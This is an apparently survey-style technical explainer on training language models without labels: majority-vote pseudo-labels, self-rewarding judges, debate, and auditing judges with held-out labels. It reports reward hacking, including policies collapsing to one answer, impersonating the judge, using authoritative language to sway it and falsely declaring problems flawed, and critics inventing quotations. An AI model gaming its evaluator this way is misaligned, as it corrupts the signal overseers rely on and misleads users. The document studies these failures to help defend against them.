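| 16 | 59% | 41% |
| 64 | 67% | 33% |
| 256 | 81% | 19% |
| 1,024 | 96% | 4% |

If the answer with probability 0.45 is correct, taking the most common answer across many samples can produce a label that is almost certainly right, even though the policy is wrong more often than right. But if that answer is 96 dollars and the correct answer, 100 dollars, has probability 0.40, the extra samples make the label almost certainly wrong. With only 16 samples, the label would still be right 41% of the time.

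Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy answers correctly, and let $V$ be the chance that the winner of the vote differs from the answer the policy really favours. The label is wrong with probability $V$ if the policy favours the correct answer and $1-V$ if it favours the wrong one, and

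$$V \le e^{-2K(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

For a question that the policy gets right 40% of the time, 256 samples give $V \le 0.006$, so the label is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. More samples remove the error due to chance, but they don't help when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. The vote count doesn't help detect this, because a wrong answer can win by as large a margin as a right one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wrong majority is a particular risk on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

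### Sharpening

Training on the majority answer strengthens whatever the policy already favoured. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening, meaning any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, such as the model's own confidence. Sharpening helps if the model has "hidden knowledge", meaning that its self-reward tracks quality but it can't easily generate the responses that score highest. Voting over 64 answers takes 64 times as much compute as generating one, but after successful sharpening, a single answer is usually the one that would have won the vote.

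He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the effect of the hard reward. Let $p$ be the policy's current probability of giving the majority answer. If a round of training fully maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, measured from the policy at the start of that round, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

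Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of 96 dollars rises from 0.45 to 0.69, 0.86 and then 0.94 over three rounds, while the probability of 100 dollars falls from 0.40 to 0.04. Real training takes one gradient step per round, which makes only part of this change. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer still converges to 1, assuming that it rises at every step and that the majority answer never changes.

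The KL penalty does little to prevent this. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the answer 96 could rise to 99.99% even if the penalty were always measured from the original policy. Shafayat and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, with $\beta = 0.001$.

He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 maths problems to see whether training on one problem corrects mistakes or only strengthens the model's existing preferences. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement, which similarly shifts probability towards answers the model already favours. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

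But training on one problem can change the answers to others. In a further test, the researchers trained on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and the answers to two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. This transfer could explain why Zuo and colleagues found that a trained policy can beat the original model's majority vote, which would otherwise be a natural upper limit on its accuracy.

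### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem. They compared the hard majority reward with a reward based on true labels, testing the models on competition problems outside the training sets. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. It matched the best results from true labels when trained on two of the sets. When trained on the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly harder problems, it reached 75% of the final performance from true labels.

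On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the majority reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. It now produced almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets ended in a similar collapse.

Sharpening alone doesn't predict this. If the policy sharpened each problem separately, it would settle on a different answer to each, and initially correct answers would stay correct. But one network answers all the problems, and giving the same answer to every problem also earns the maximum reward. So the majority answer can change, which breaks the assumption that it stays fixed.

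He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers for five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Almost every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive. The decline was slower with majority voting than with either of these rewards.

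Test-time training on a few questions tends to be more stable. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a maths competition. They argue that once all the answers to a question agree, every reward equals the group average, so the updates stop. However, training produced only limited gains in majority-vote accuracy. This is expected from sharpening, which helps mainly by making single answers match the vote.

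### When the policy usually favours a wrong answer

He and colleagues conclude that small datasets make majority-vote training safe even if the initial answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues found a counterexample with a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, yet the average share of answers agreeing with the majority rose steadily toward one while accuracy fell to zero.

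Only 0.8% of the model's answers were correct before training, so its accuracy could not fall much. On the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, majority-vote training reduced the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

These failures were a minority of the 30 cases Wang and colleagues tested, which covered five models on six benchmarks. Ordinary majority-vote training improved accuracy in 23 cases, reduced it in 4 and collapsed in 3, based on accuracy at the end of training rather than at its peak. A developer without labels wouldn't know which outcome they had, because agreement can rise in all three.

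### Noise, coupling and over-reward

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) distinguishes three properties of a self-generated reward. Let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the true reward (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own answers alone would produce.

**Reward noise** is the average distance from the true reward:

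$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|$$

In the group of 20 answers to the coat problem, the hard reward is wrong for every answer of 96 or 100, so its noise is $0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85$. The soft reward's noise is 0.45. If 100 and 96 swapped shares, the noise would be zero for the hard reward and about 0.42 for the soft one. Soft rewards therefore limit the damage from a wrong majority but give a weaker signal when the majority is right.

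**Self-feedback bias** measures the coupling between policy and reward:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

It is 1 for both the hard and soft rewards, because the policy's own answers determine them completely.

**Symmetry bias** compares under-reward with over-reward. Let FN be the average amount by which rewards are too low, FP the average amount by which they are too high, and $p_t$ the share of correct answers. Then

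$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The subtracted term is what the ratio would be if errors were equally likely for correct and wrong answers. Negative values mean too much over-reward. The measure is most useful over many problems. For the hard reward on the coat problem alone, the measure is $0.40/0.45 - 0.40/0.60 = 0.22$. Adding a second problem that the policy always gets right leaves FN/FP unchanged but raises the share of correct answers to 0.70, so the value drops to $0.89 - 2.33 = -1.44$.

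To study these properties separately, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers. They first flipped some of the true rewards at random, then changed the balance between the two kinds of error, and finally made the rewards depend on the policy's current predictions.

Noise did the clearest harm. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At a fixed level of noise, over-reward was worse than under-reward, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it, while failing to reward a correct one weakens a useful update. Coupling amplified updates in both directions, so it helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong. The experiment doesn't measure the three effects on a common scale. They also occur together in ordinary majority-vote training, where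 noise builds up and errors drift toward over-reward.

### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid collapse. One was early stopping, which needs a small number of true labels. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point. Early stopping preserves the early gains but doesn't extend them.

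They also generated all the majority labels once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with constantly updated labels. A policy that gives the same answer everywhere would no longer earn the maximum reward, because the labels differ between problems, but wrong labels are never corrected during the run.

The third approach was to train on easier problems. Using only the easiest third of DAPO prevented reward hacking over three passes through the data and performed about as well as training on the whole set with true labels. This worked whether the researchers chose the problems by the original model's true accuracy or by the size of its majority, which requires no labels. Majority size is less reliable when errors are systematic, since a coat problem would count as easy if 90% of the answers were the same wrong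 answer of 96 dollars.

### Pooling several policies

If policies make different mistakes, combining their votes can correct a wrong majority. Suppose a second policy answers the coat problem with 100 in 50% of samples and with 96 in 30%. Averaging the two policies' shares gives 45% for 100 and 37.5% for 96, so the label is now correct. If both policies favour 96, combining their votes doesn't help.

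Tan and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), pools two policies that train on different questions, which keeps them more diverse. It mixes the hard and soft rewards, weighting the hard one more when the policies are jointly confident. When confidence is low, it trains on fewer of the majority answers. At the end, it merges the two networks into one.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested it on six maths benchmarks, sampling eight answers per problem:

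| Training reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Soft majority | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Hard majority | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Majority across rephrased questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER recovered most of the gap between majority voting and true labels while using the same total number of sampled answers. Removing the pooling hurt performance more than any other change to the method. When the pooled majority was wrong, the selection step lowered the average reward error only from 65.5% among all answers to 50.5% among the selected ones.

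The last column shows a drawback of sharpening. Every reward without labels raised average accuracy but reduced the number of problems that the policy could solve at least once. The soft reward reduced this number most, even though it is less noisy when the majority is wrong. After training on the soft reward, the policy solved only a few more problems in eight attempts than in one, so it was probably giving nearly the same answer every time.

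### Correcting the vote

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, add a frozen judge to the soft reward. The judge is a copy of the policy made before training, and it scores each solution for correctness, reasoning and use of the image in the question. The reward is the answer's frequency multiplied by a factor $g(s)$, which rises with the judge's score $s$ but stays within fixed limits so that a noisy judge can't dominate the reward.

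On the coat problem, 100 dollars would get the higher reward if its factor were more than 12.5% larger than the factor for 96, since $0.45/0.40 = 1.125$. If 96 had already reached 90% and 100 had fallen to 8%, the factor for 100 would have to be more than 11 times as large, which the limits may not allow. The correction is therefore most likely to work early in training. It also depends on the copy detecting the mistake, and a model that tends to add 20% back may also accept that method when it judges.

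For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, average accuracy on two visual maths tests rose from 22.65% to 24.45% with the hard majority reward and to 22.85% with the soft one. Adding the judge to the soft reward raised it to 26.90%, and changing how the method compares rewards within a group raised it to 27.55%. Using only the judge's score as the reward gave 24.20%. Wu and colleagues tried six other models. The hard majority reward made two of them worse on both tests, while the full method improved all six.

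Other methods are more cautious about weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if it meets strict criteria, and also labels some answers as wrong. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is split. If a question once had a unanimous answer and the majority later changes, their method trains on the earlier solutions again. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of their 30 cases, but collapsed on AIME 2025 with two of the models. They designed it to reduce errors from chance, and say that correcting a wrong answer that the model favours generally requires outside supervision.

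*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the answers counted in a vote. A calculator that takes 20% off 96 dollars would expose the mistake whether 45% or 99% of the policy's answers were 96.

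## Training a policy against a judge that has no answer key

Majority voting works only where a program can match final answers, whereas a judge can score any kind of answer, including an essay. A reference-free judge takes a question and a candidate answer, with no answer key, and returns a score or a verdict. Training follows the usual loop of sampling answers from the policy, scoring them with the judge and updating the policy, but the judge is often the policy itself with a different prompt. After each update, the developer either keeps the old judge or replaces it with the updated model.

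The case for this loop is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player might have to reach 19 using numbers from 2, 3, 5 and 7. Finding (7 × 3) − 2 takes a search, but checking it takes two operations. However, nothing in the loop ensures that the judge does the check, so an answer that only looks right can earn the full reward.

### Models that reward themselves

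In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on human-written conversations and on examples of scoring answers out of five. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair for DPO, and the updated model was the judge in the next round.

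The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% before the loop to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also measured the judge's accuracy by counting how often it ordered pairs of held-out answers the same way people had. Agreement rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. A model fine-tuned without the scoring examples reached only 65.1%, so most of the judge's improvement over that model came from those examples, which the researchers had filtered using human rankings.

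People also wrote the held-out answers, so the test answers came from a different distribution than the ones the judge scored in training. The policy's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and its maths hardly improved. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their loop leads to reward hacking.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The same model takes a third role as meta-judge, comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer to pick the more accurate one. Those choices become additional training pairs. Training ran for four rounds, but only the first two trained the judge. The length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding with the same control on answer length.

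The researchers again tested the judge against human rankings, this time of 580 held-out answers. Because those answers differed from the ones the judge scores in training, the researchers also tested it on answers from the original model, which are more similar. Nobody had ranked these, so they used GPT-4's rankings in place of human ones.

Gains from this kind of training don't always last. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a Llama 3-based policy trained on its own judgments fell from about 22% after two rounds to less than 20% after three. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop.

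In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, which let them track the judge's errors during training. Their judge was a fixed copy of the original policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. It received only the final answer, so the policy couldn't influence its verdict with commentary.

The researchers tested four judge prompts on Countdown. With three of them, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true performance fell. Training with the fourth and most explicit prompt worked about as well as training with a rule-based checker, and both improved on the original model by roughly 20%. The researchers had refined that prompt to reduce false positives, which a developer can't count without some true labels.

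On a set of integration problems, the judge's false-positive rate was around 10% and rose slowly, but the policy kept improving. In another run, the model also wrote its own practice problems. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement, but the exam has only 20 problems, so small differences in score mean little. The gain was larger when GPT-4o judged a stronger solver. GPT-4o scored 42% when it took the exam, but the solver improved from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the run ended.

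An imperfect judge can provide useful rewards, even to a policy that is better at the task than the judge is. The possible gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong.

### The judge-truth gap and its ceiling

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

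$$p = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the judge-truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

The gap is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. For the judge that graded 100 answers to the coat problem, this is $0.6 \times 0.75 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.41$, or 41 points, as before.

A judge can have a small gap and still be inaccurate, because the two kinds of error cancel. If half the answers are correct and both error rates are 30%, the gap is zero even though 30% of the verdicts are wrong.

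The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so

$$p - a \le 1 - a$$

The gap can be at most 5 points for a policy with 95% accuracy and 80 points for one with 20% accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. No experiment could violate this ceiling. The experiments in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, test how close the gap comes to it, although the paper calls the ceiling falsifiable. Zhou also computes the ceiling from accuracy before training, which is valid only if accuracy doesn't fall. If training lowers accuracy from 60% to 40%, the ceiling rises from 40 points to 60.

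### Self-play on school maths

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B both to answer GSM8K problems and to judge the answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. It then trained with DPO on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Zhou measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems with an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

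The judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8% across three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. With five rounds of training and a smaller test set, acceptance was near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

The wrong answers became more convincing during training. Zhou tested this with a frozen copy of the original judge, since the judge's network was changing too and greater leniency could also have caused the rise. The frozen copy's false-positive rate was 65% on wrong answers from before training and 89% on those from after. The newly accepted answers tended to be shorter, with a clean structure and wrong arithmetic. Judges from other model families also accepted many of them.

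The judge's starting error rates help explain why accuracy didn't improve. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If accepted and rejected answers were paired at random, about 27% of the pairs would favour a correct answer over a wrong one, and only 2% would do the opposite. But in about 70% of pairs, both answers would be wrong, and the real share is probably higher because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Those pairs contain no information about correctness, only about which wrong answers the judge accepts.

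In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the answer key and left the rest of the training unchanged. The judge-truth gap moved by less than 1 point, whereas training on the judge's verdicts had raised acceptance by 14 points on the same measure. This is good evidence that the judge's reward causes the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points even with true labels, so the setup left little room for any reward to improve the policy. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore weaker evidence about the judge than the rising acceptance is.

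### What suppressing the reasoning limits

Zhou's main setting suppresses the policy's reasoning. The prompt asks for nothing but a short structured record with a final answer and a trace, and the model's extended thinking is switched off. This is why a capable model gets only 20% on school maths. Zhou did it deliberately, to create a large share of wrong answers on a familiar task. When the model could reason step by step, the gap was much smaller:

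| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The step-by-step result comes from a single run on a variant of GSM8K. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run, but few answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too strict.

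The main result applies most directly to tasks that a policy usually gets wrong, graded by a judge that gives quick verdicts. The 74-point gap thus doesn't estimate what happens when a modern reasoning model trains on school maths. The judge also had little room to reason, because it had to return its scores and an explanation within 256 tokens. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, it rejected almost all of the wrong answers.

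Zhou tested one such task without suppressing the model's reasoning. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote programs for LiveCodeBench problems with its thinking switched on, then judged them itself. When the judge chose among 16 programs instead of grading a single one, the gap grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This is best-of-N selection rather than training, and the model is small, but the result shows that the gap doesn't depend on an artificial answer format.

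Inflation doesn't always occur, even on GSM8K. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, which started at 24% accuracy. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. The ceiling on the gap was the same in all five runs, so it doesn't predict how large the gap will be.

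### Training with an opponent

Judges can also fail when the policy reasons freely and is right most of the time. In a debate-training study, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge, a smaller frozen model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy, but it didn't affect the reward.

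In the single-policy baseline, the policy writes a solution and the judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of verdicts that accept the answer. In debate, the same network also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both roles can reason privately before they write. The critic is there only to improve the training signal, and the developer uses only the solver's first answer at deployment.

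The baseline's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

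With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true labels reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered this share of the difference between the baseline and true labels:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The 45% is a ratio of two small differences, and the improvement itself is about 2 percentage points. The experiment had three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with true labels. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

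According to the paper, the stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak. The baseline loses little if training stops at the right moment, but a developer without an answer key can't tell when that is. Part of the stability may come from slower training, though. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so after the same number of steps it had had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge. But in matches between earlier and later versions of the two players, neither improved consistently after about 40% of training, which suggests that the solver had leveled off and wasn't just learning more slowly.

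### Critics that fool the judge

The critic's reward also depended on getting solutions rejected, so training could teach it to mislead the judge. In early experiments, its critiques kept getting longer, it won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They now think debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

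Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques that, even with the limits, were full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. Some critiques identified steps that the solver had really skipped, while others contained only minor objections to the wording of the problem. One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received no reward for conceding.

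They argue that this needn't be a failure. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, because a solution that survives such an attack is more likely to be sound. But they admit that their critics fell short of this ideal. A word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, so the limit that keeps training stable may let some wrong solutions through.

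The researchers then weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The baseline quickly learned to fool it. Debate worked better, and adding a rebuttal by the solver raised accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge. The weak judge was easily swayed, and the critics trained with it learned to invent quotations from the solution.

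Two simpler changes to the baseline failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and splitting solutions into short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy. When the policy trained on a fifth of the problems, its gains from true labels carried over poorly to new problems, but skill at convincing the judge carried over well. One possible reason hacking takes hold so readily is that a phrase that fools the judge on one problem may work on all of them, whereas a mathematical technique solves only some.

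Maths with a known final answer is a favourable case for debate, because a critic can point to a definite mistake. On questions of taste or research strategy, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive. The study provides no evidence about such questions.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic can help only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge uses it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this without any training. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model served as solver and critic and the weaker one as judge. The tasks were competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer and no critic argued against it.

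The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 14 to 16 points on a score that weights correct and wrong answers equally. It made almost no difference in the other two. Where it helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers, an error that rewards bad work.

All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for a pair to improve. In the pairs that improved, the critic was also clearly better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In one programming task, the critic pointed out that a solution allowed a three-node tree whose subtree sizes added up to 3, although the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

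In one pair that didn't improve, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program had a special rule for zero. With a critic, 31% of that judge's correct verdicts rested on real checking, down from 82% without one. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a small labelled sample before using debate to produce rewards. Their explanation is plausible but far from established, since it rests on only five pairs.

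DeepMind's researchers found a related difficulty in training critics to convince a weaker judge, even with true labels. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or noisy.

The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N sampling as a low-compute substitute for training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model judged every combination. Choosing the judge's top-rated solution lowered accuracy on programming problems, but not when the judge also read a critique. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made no detectable difference to accuracy. A rebuttal helped on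 programming problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

At DeepMind, by contrast, preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The difference in method may explain the different results. Unlike selecting among 50 solutions to one problem, thousands of training updates can produce a trick that works across all problems, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also covered only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

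### Fixed and moving judges

A fixed judge, like the one in the debate study, keeps the same weights throughout training, while a moving judge changes with the policy, as in self-rewarding. A fixed judge can't become more lenient, so a developer can compare its scores over time, but its flaws also remain for the policy to exploit. A moving judge can improve as the model does, but it can also drift, and nothing in the training loop shows whether it is improving or drifting.

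The contrast is easiest to see when the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, the case that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $r = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, $\beta = 1$ and the penalty applies to changes from the previous round, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^2 \quad\text{(moving judge)}$$

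$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\pi_0(y \mid x) \quad\text{(fixed judge)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Suppose 96 dollars starts with a probability of 0.45 and 100 dollars with 0.40, a ratio of 1.125. After five rounds, the ratio is $1.125^6 \approx 2$ with the fixed judge and $1.125^{32} \approx 43$ with the moving one. Both judges favour the wrong answer, but the moving judge's preference grows with the policy's, so the error takes over much sooner. If 100 had started ahead, the moving judge would have reached the right answer sooner too.

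Direct comparisons with ordinary judges are scarce. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had Llama 3 8B write down what each of its answers lacked. A separate model compared the answer with this critique, and answers more similar to their critiques scored higher. The policy won 52.0% of comparisons with the original model when the judge was fixed, 51.3% when the judge changed during training, and 49.9% when the scores were random. With 1,000 comparisons each, none of these differences is statistically significant. Stranges and Yang hypothesize that training is less stable when the judge's standards keep changing.

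The other experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether the judge should be fixed or updated during training. Simonds and colleagues blame their fixed judge for the plateau on the integration exam and propose updating it. Yuan and colleagues updated their judge, and it agreed slightly more with human rankings after each round. Zhou's judge was also updated, and by the end it accepted about 90% of wrong answers. The frozen copy accepted nearly as many, so keeping the judge fixed would probably not have made it reliable on those answers.

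Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this. Debate counters it with a critic that keeps adapting while the judge stays the same. Moonshot instead updated Kimi K2's critic using answer keys. Unlike the updates in self-rewarding training, these can correct an error that the policy and judge share.

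## Measuring a judge's accuracy with true labels

Even a few true labels let a developer measure a judge's error rates directly. The labels must stay out of training, and the judge must never see them. Zhou calls such held-out labels a hidden anchor. If the labels affected the reward, the policy could improve on the labelled prompts alone, and the measurement would miss errors on all the others.

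Labels can also leak through the developer's choices. Suppose a developer tries 20 judge prompts on the same 200 labelled answers and keeps the best. If every prompt is really 80% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, the winning prompt will score about 85% by luck. To measure its accuracy properly, the developer needs a second set of labels that weren't used to choose it.

### The audit

A full audit has five steps:

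1. Sample prompts from the training distribution, generate answers with the current policy, and record the judge's verdict on each one.
2. Label a random subset using a source independent of the judge. Human labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts.
3. Estimate the true-positive rate from the correct answers and the false-positive rate from the wrong ones. Compute the judge-truth gap as well.
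4. Label extra answers from among those with the highest rewards, and reweight the results.
5. Repeat with new answers and new labels as training goes on.

The fourth step is needed because training makes highly rewarded answers more common, so errors among them matter most. Suppose the policy has written 10,000 answers, and the developer labels 250 of the 500 with the highest rewards and 250 of the other 9,500. Of the labeled answers, 40% in the top group and 10% in the rest are wrong. The plain average of 25% is too high because top answers are half the sample but only 5% of all answers. Weighting each label by the number of answers it represents, 2 in the top group and 38 in the rest, gives the correct estimate of $0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 11.5\%$.

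A random sample of 500 would have contained only about 25 top answers, leaving a margin of error of 19 points on their error rate. Including 250 top answers reduces that margin to 6 points but makes the estimate for the whole set slightly less precise.

An audit before training can also give some warning of reward hacking. Zhou multiplies the judge's false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers to get the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. That share was 51% for the Qwen3-4B policy whose acceptance rate later rose so much. Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers more strictly, accepting 13% of the wrong ones, and its gap grew less. The score only ranks settings by risk, so later audits are still needed even when it is low.

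### How many labels

For a rate $q$ estimated from $n$ independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest at $q = 0.5$, where reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,070 labels. Halving it to 1.5 points takes four times as many.

For a false-positive rate, $n$ is the number of wrong answers in the sample. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a random sample needs about 10,700 labels to include 1,070 wrong answers. Auditing a judge therefore takes more labels when the policy is good, even though a good policy leaves less room for a large judge-truth gap.

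A different calculation applies when the judge makes no mistakes in the sample. If its false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no false positives among $n$ wrong answers would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So if the judge rejects all of about 300 wrong answers, its false-positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the same bound requires about 470 wrong answers. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because optimising against the judge's scores can make rare errors common. Bounding the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers, all rejected.

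These figures assume independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to share mistakes. With $k$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $c$ between them, $n$ labels have an effective sample size of $n/(1+(k-1)c)$. At eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 1,070 labels give about as much information as 240 independent ones. Labelling one answer per prompt avoids the problem.

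### Correcting the acceptance rate

Judging is cheap, so a developer may have verdicts on 100,000 answers and labels on only 1,000. The verdicts can still help to estimate the policy's accuracy $a$. As before, the acceptance rate is $p = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$, and solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

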